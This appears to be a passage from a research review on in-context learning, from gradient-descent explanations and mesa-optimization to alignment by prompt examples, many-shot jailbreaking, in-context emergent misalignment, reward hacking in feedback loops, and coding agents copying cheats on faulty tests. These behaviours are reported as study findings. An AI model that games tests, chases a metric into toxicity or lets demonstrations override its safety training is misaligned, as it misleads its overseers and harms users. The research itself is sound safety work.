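With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.1, the step gives w = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The prediction for x = 3 is then 3, half the correct value of 6. A second layer could take another step, to w = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5, and each further layer would halve the remaining error.

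Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that training can find this solution. They trained small transformers with linear attention on random regression problems, mostly with ten examples each. A single trained layer made almost the same predictions as one well-chosen gradient step, including on inputs outside the training range. After rescaling, averaging the layer's weights with hand-built ones gave the same loss. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. When x and y arrived as separate tokens, as they do in an ordinary prompt, the first layer learned to copy neighbouring tokens together, much like the early head that feeds an induction head, and the second layer took the gradient step. The match was looser with standard attention. The team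 suggests that language models learn in context in a similar way, but they tested only small networks on simple regression.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that a network trained only on regression problems shows what a transformer can do, not what a language model trained on ordinary text does. At the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built solution also needs key and query matrices that are more than 99.99 percent zeros, but LLaMA's real matrices are far denser. In addition, a gradient step on a whole batch gives the same result whatever order the examples are in, while a language model's answer depends on their order.

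Shen and colleagues then compared the two processes directly, by giving LLaMA-7B up to eight demonstrations in a prompt or fine-tuning it on the same ones. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between the prompted and the fine-tuned model than between two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. On a news-classification set, fine-tuning on eight examples reached 42 percent accuracy. Fine-tuning on 512 examples reached 69 percent, about what prompting achieved with a few. This is good evidence that prompting does not work in the same way as fine-tuning the model. It is weaker evidence against von Oswald's idea that the gradient step updates a small model implicit in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning single matrices, but they could not search all the places where the small model might be, and they call the equivalence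 between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

A later theorem may seem to settle the matter in favour of optimisation. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is W. Let *a* be the attention layer's output for the current token without the context, and *a* + *d* its output with it. Then removing the context and changing the weights by

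ΔW = (W*d*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

leaves the block's output the same, because (W + ΔW)*a* = W*a* + W*d* = W(*a* + *d*). The context acts just like a change of weights. Dherin and colleagues also show that the changes caused by successive tokens take the form of gradient steps.

The theorem holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained network, which learns nothing useful from its context. The paper notes that the gradient form is a matter of algebra, since one can write any series of changes as gradient steps on a loss constructed to fit them. ΔW also differs from one token to the next, so the prompt does not produce a single updated model. In a transformer trained on regression, the implicit changes did point in much the same direction as the changes from real fine-tuning. This result is evidence about such transformers and does not follow from the theorem alone.

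Inference and optimisation can also coincide. For linear regression with normally distributed weights and noise, the Bayesian average is a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights, and gradient descent can approach that fit. According to Shen and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues found behaviour like gradient descent only in their smaller networks, while larger ones came close to the Bayesian optimum.

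### Mesa-optimization

The word "optimiser" has a particular meaning in AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search. Mesa-optimization occurs when training produces a model that is itself an optimiser. The programmers choose the training objective, but the model's own objective is whichever one happened to produce good results in training. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to seek either doors or red things, and the difference shows only when it meets a door of another colour, such as blue. An agent that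 seeks red things would still navigate well, but it would head for red things instead of the blue door.

One argument about in-context learning is that transformers fit the examples in their prompts by gradient descent, which is a form of optimisation, so training has already produced mesa-optimizers that may have the wrong objectives. Von Oswald and colleagues say that their trained networks become mesa-optimizers. But given Shen and colleagues' objections, it remains unproven that language models fit the examples in their prompts by gradient descent.

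Even the small networks fit the definition only loosely. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers because they search through possible parameters, so a deep network that improves an implicit linear model layer by layer could reasonably count as one. A single layer is a weaker case because it computes one weighted sum without comparing alternatives, and the loss appears only in a person's derivation of the formula.

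Even if these networks are optimisers, their objective is only to reduce the squared error on the pairs in the current prompt. That objective ends with the prediction and does not extend to later prompts or to what anyone does with the answer. Fitting a regression in this way is not pursuing a goal in the world. The main concern in the 2019 paper is optimisers whose objectives and procedures "generalize to the real world".

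A defender of the argument can reply that the regression result shows training can find an optimisation procedure nobody programmed, so larger models might find others with wider objectives. That is possible, but the case for danger then depends on those other procedures, and the regression result provides little evidence about them. Optimisation can also cause harm without a mesa-optimizer. In-context reward hacking, for example, requires no search inside the network. It occurs when the results of a deployed model's outputs return to it as context, leading it to raise a measured score in harmful ways.

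### Trial and error in context

Algorithm distillation is a harder case, because what improves is a policy for acting in an environment. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) first ran ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, on many separate tasks. They saved each agent's whole learning history and trained a transformer to predict the next action from the history so far. Because the agents improved over time, the transformer had to represent that improvement to predict their actions accurately. They then fixed the transformer's weights and let it act in new tasks, with only its own actions and rewards as context.

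The transformer got better with experience. In one environment, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a nine-by-nine room. The transformer had seen fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of positions in training, yet it came close to the best possible score when tested on combinations that were mostly new to it. It also needed fewer attempts than the algorithm it had imitated. A transformer trained only on skilled play usually failed to explore. In another room environment, near-optimal learning required a context long enough to hold two to four attempts.

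The objection about goals in the world is weaker here, since the transformer acts on an environment and changes its behaviour until it receives rewards. But Hubinger's definition concerns a model's internals, and Laskin and colleagues studied only behaviour. The transformer may search for actions that bring reward, or it may apply a learned rule about what an improving agent does next. Both would produce similar behaviour in these small environments. Their behaviour could differ in a new setting, where a searcher might find a route to reward that no training history contained.

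Language models are not systematically trained on such histories, and researchers disagree about whether they learn from rewards in context. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt a task repeatedly, with all its earlier attempts and their numerical scores in the prompt. The model's answers improved with more attempts on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing, simulated science experiments and competition mathematics, and they were worse when the scores were left out. Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning takes place while the model runs.

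In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this by falsifying the scores. On two programming benchmarks and the same simulated science experiments, Qwen-3.5-9B improved almost as much with inverted scores as with true ones, and about equally with random scores or none. In a second experiment, six models each saw five fixed attempts at 30 problems from each programming benchmark. True scores beat all three alternatives (no context, random scores and inverted scores) in only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. That count somewhat understates the effect of rewards, because ties counted against them, including any where a model solved the problem under every condition.

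Including earlier attempts in the prompt mattered more than including their scores, but shuffled or corrupted attempts helped about as much as real ones, so the content of the attempts mattered little. The attempts also led to copying. When Qwen was shown its earlier programs without scores, the share of its new programs that matched one of them rose from 16 to 34 percent. The worst program in the context went from 0.7 to 3.1 percent of new outputs, and the best from 1.1 to 1.8. Adding true scores changed these to 2.5 and 3.0 percent, so the scores had some effect, but the worst program still came up more than three times as often as it did without any context. Kwon and colleagues kept at most ten attempts in the prompt, whereas Song and colleagues kept as many as would fit, which may account for part of the disagreement. The six models were small or mid-range, up to GPT-5-mini, and the copying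 figures come from Qwen alone, so a frontier model might use the scores more.

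## How examples in the context change a model's safety

Olsson and colleagues warn that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour harder to anticipate. Their warning holds even if a prompt only brings out what the model already learned in training, since that could be something unwanted that no test elicited. In-context learning can also improve a model's behaviour, and this was one of its first uses in safety research.

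### Example conversations and context distillation

A base model can continue a conversation, but not necessarily as a good assistant would. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's message. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote them without much care for design, before any of the tests existed. The team tested the prompt on models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using about 200 questions in which the model had to choose the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers.

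The prompt of example conversations raised scores, and larger models scored higher with it than smaller ones. Harmlessness also improved, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. When the models continued toxic text, the prompt reduced the toxicity of their output, with a greater reduction in larger models. The prompt made small models worse at programming but slightly helped the two largest. Askell and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at recognising what kind of assistant the conversations imply.

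They did not expect prompting to be enough. A model may imitate someone who sounds honest without being honest about itself, for example by implying that it can book a flight when it cannot.

The conversations also took up more than half of the context window. Context distillation avoids this by training the prompt's effect into the weights. A copy of the model reads ordinary text X without the prompt C, and training moves its predictions towards those that the original makes with the prompt in place. The loss is

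L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)) = Σ p₀(X | C) ln [p₀(X | C) / p_θ(X)],

where p₀ is the original model and p_θ the copy. Suppose the original, with the prompt, gives a polite reply a probability of 0.8 and a rude one 0.2, while the copy starts at 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is then 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4, or about 0.83. It reaches zero only when the copy gives the polite reply a probability of 0.8 without the prompt.

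Fine-tuning a model on the conversations themselves would have a different effect from putting them in its prompt. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. If developers fine-tune it on that list instead, it learns that such lists are common, but it doesn't predict that a new text will open with 64. Context distillation did about as well as the prompt on many of the tests, though people comparing the two preferred the prompted model about 53 percent of the time.

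### URIAL

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, asked how much alignment training a short prompt could replace. They first had fine-tuned models answer 1,000 requests, then checked how the corresponding base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the token first 77.7 percent of the time and in its top three 92.2 percent of the time. Most of the other tokens were stylistic, such as greetings and transitions, or belonged to refusals and warnings. Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment training mainly teaches a way of speaking.

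This comparison probably understates the effect of the training. The base model is given everything the fine-tuned model has written so far, so once an answer opens with "I'm sorry", the base model tends to predict the rest of the refusal too. One changed word can therefore determine the whole answer but count as only one disagreement.

The URIAL method puts 1,011 tokens of general instructions and three fixed examples before the user's question. One example is a question about hurting a friend who stole money, with an answer that explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive. OpenAI models assigned the scores in the table on a scale from 1 to 5. The average covers six qualities, including safety.

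| Model | Average | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, no examples | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, examples retrieved for each question | 3.72 | 2.17 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL with three examples | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL with eight examples | 4.37 | 4.97 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, fine-tuned | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL with three examples | 4.63 | 4.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 4.44 | 4.75 |

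An earlier paper, *In-Context Alignment* (2023), retrieved examples similar to the user's question. URIAL's fixed examples worked much better, especially for safety. However, the safety score comes from 200 harmful requests chosen in advance, so it doesn't show how well URIAL would resist a user who keeps changing tactics.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found that URIAL usually falls short of fine-tuning. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, base GPT-4 with URIAL scored 7.96 on first turns and 5.04 on second turns, while fine-tuned GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Some of URIAL's success came from its settings for choosing tokens. With those settings and no prompt, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

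Adding good examples raised first-turn scores, but the gains stopped after 10 to 30 examples. Second-turn scores fell, probably because every example was a single exchange. Two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same small sets of examples, first-turn scores were about as good as with prompting and second-turn scores were clearly better. They suspect that a model mainly picks up a style of response from its prompt. But the content of the examples also matters. When the team paired each of six questions with the answer to another, Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score dropped from 7.81 to 2.13. Random labels reduced performance far less in Min and colleagues' classification tasks. Zhao and colleagues did not test safety.

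They also added the best of 100 candidate examples to URIAL, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two further examples added only 0.20. According to Lin and colleagues, Bai and colleagues (2022) combined prompting with training, using a 14-example prompt and context distillation as part of training on human feedback. *Inference-time*, a page in a review of safety research, still lists improving a model's behaviour with rules and examples in the prompt as a research agenda. But several of the recent papers it lists study how in-context learning works rather than how to align a model with it. According to the page, the agenda may also require assuming that alignment is a superficial feature of a model.

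### Hundreds of examples

Small context windows used to limit how far a prompt could move a model from what it had learned in training. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) gave models of up to 70 billion parameters as many examples with reversed labels as their context windows could hold. The models learned the reversed labels more slowly than arbitrary ones, and the paper concluded that no prompt could overcome the effect of preferences from training. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) used longer windows and found that many-shot prompting, with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, can override such preferences.

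The Bayesian account may explain why the number of examples matters. Suppose a model starts with odds of a million to one against the labels being reversed, and each example shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.1. After 10 examples, the odds are still about 386,000 to one against. After 145 they are even, and after 300 they are more than two million to one in favour. Real models need not follow this arithmetic, and the early plateau that Zhao and colleagues found shows that hundreds of examples don't help with everything.

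Examples in the context can help or harm a model. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) found that they can give a model a bias related to text length, which makes it worse at its task, and can also remove such a bias. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that demonstrations of unwanted behaviour weaken the effect of safety training, and that this weakening follows a power law in the number of demonstrations.

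A defence therefore cannot just stop a model from learning from its prompt, because legitimate users depend on the same ability. Shorter context windows would limit good and bad examples alike. Stronger initial training may only increase the number of examples needed to change the model's behaviour. In the arithmetic above, making the initial odds a thousand times longer raises the number needed for even odds from 145 to only 217. A more selective defence would examine what the examples demonstrate, or tell the model which parts of its context may guide its behaviour. Anyone testing such a defence should also check that the model can still learn a harmless new task from many examples.

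### Misaligned answers from a few examples

In emergent misalignment, exposure to a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers first saw it in fine-tuned models, and Afonin and colleagues (2026) then produced it using only examples in the prompt. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading harmful text is enough to cause it.

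One experiment used sets of eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports. The same words appeared either as an assistant's answers to earlier questions or as excerpts from documents. The model then answered 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. One was about feeling isolated after a move abroad. When the reckless advice had appeared as an assistant's answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt. When it had appeared as document excerpts, the model suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

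Across ten sets of financial advice, Gemini gave misaligned answers 30.6 percent of the time after demonstrations and 0.6 percent after documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3 and 0.8 percent. The gaps were almost as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or illegality, so the model was not just repeating bad advice on the same topic.

Further tests on Gemini showed that the effect needed both harmful content and a cue to imitate it. The same financial advice had no effect when the prompt labelled it as examples of what not to do. When the prompt asked the model to continue in the style of the documents, misaligned answers rose from none to 68 percent. The same request with harmless documents of similar length produced none. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction following would give the same pattern, so these tests don't identify a mechanism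 inside the model. The demonstrations are more worrying because they contained no explicit request to imitate them.

The effect depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of 10.9 points for financial advice, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. In Gemini, the gap was largest with two to eight examples of bad behaviour and shrank with more, as the model refused more often.

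Such results also depend on how researchers measure misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that misalignment rates in fine-tuned models vary with the questions, the judge and the cut-off, and that a loss of ability can look like misalignment. Liu and colleagues addressed some of these problems by excluding incoherent answers and having people grade a sample without knowing which condition each answer came from. The graders found misaligned answers in 31.3 percent of the financial demonstration cases and in none of the document cases.

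Liu and colleagues also tested a selective defence, a system message that marked the harmful block as untrusted evidence. The model treats system messages as more authoritative than the user's text. In four tests of 105 answers each, the researchers explicitly asked the model to imitate the block. It gave misaligned answers 40 to 56 percent of the time without the system message and never with it. The model could still use facts from the block when the message was present. The team did not try attacks optimised against this defence.

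### In-context reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. It usually develops in training, but Pan and colleagues (2024) described how feedback loops can cause it in a deployed model whose weights stay fixed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an agent whose posts grow more toxic as it pursues engagement on social media. The loop runs roughly like this:

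1. An operator asks the agent for posts that attract as much engagement as possible. The agent publishes one, and a program counts the likes and replies.
2. The program adds the post and its count to the context and asks for another.
3. The model writes a post that it predicts will do better. If angry posts attract more replies, this often means a sharper tone.
4. The new post and its count enter the context, and the next post starts from that tone.

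Nobody asked for toxicity, and nothing in the loop measures it. Each post may be only slightly harsher than the last, so testing posts one at a time could miss the trend.

Pan and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires a harmful side effect, but *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) uses a broader one. In its experiments, a model writes an essay, grades it under a different prompt and revises it using its own feedback. The paper counts it as reward hacking when the model's grades move well away from human readers' grades. *COBALT* (2026) studied programming tasks with incorrect tests and found that even the latest models often changed their code to satisfy the faulty feedback.

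*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) links this kind of adaptation to in-context reinforcement learning. But the models that Kwon and colleagues tested copied their earlier attempts and made little use of the scores. The engagement loop might also work without the scores, because a model that already associates outrage with engagement could start with a sharp post and then copy its tone. Running the loop with false engagement counts would help show whether the model is learning from the scores or copying its earlier posts.

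### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work also give one another examples. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each model session as one agent. The agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed it or report the fault.

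In the first experiments, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' submissions. There, 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where submissions had no labels, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

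Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the cheats in the record, 34 percent of the agents that saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. After the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82 percent when it was already marked as accepted in the record.

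Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Not all Claude models resist copying, however. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave agents code from a model that had learned to cheat in training. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in up to 85 percent of its submissions, and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1 percent. Hu and colleagues say some models may rarely copy the cheat because they cannot carry it out. Having an agent review the code let fewer cheats through, but separate reviewers sometimes rejected honest solutions too.

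All of this is in-context learning in the broad sense, but calling it that doesn't explain what the agents take from the record. Vaid considers two possibilities. The record may give the agents a method that works, or it may signal that cheating is allowed.

The first is in-context learning in the narrow sense, and some of the evidence supports it. Showing single agents a working cheat, without saying where it came from, raised the number that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60. Agents also copied cheats that were marked as rejected in the record, which gave them a method but no permission. However, having a method doesn't explain all of the cheating. Telling single agents in one sentence that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, without showing them an example, was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat. In another experiment, 96 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68 percent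 did when they were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance. So the agents seem to use both the method and the permission.

Both could be forms of Bayesian inference, with each accepted cheat counting as evidence that nobody enforces the rule, but a test of the mechanism would be more informative. Vaid also found the effect in two open models of about 8 billion parameters, which are small enough for researchers to switch off the attention heads that carry function vectors. If the agents then stopped copying the cheat but still responded to the sentence about acceptance, that would suggest the method and the permission work through different parts of the model.
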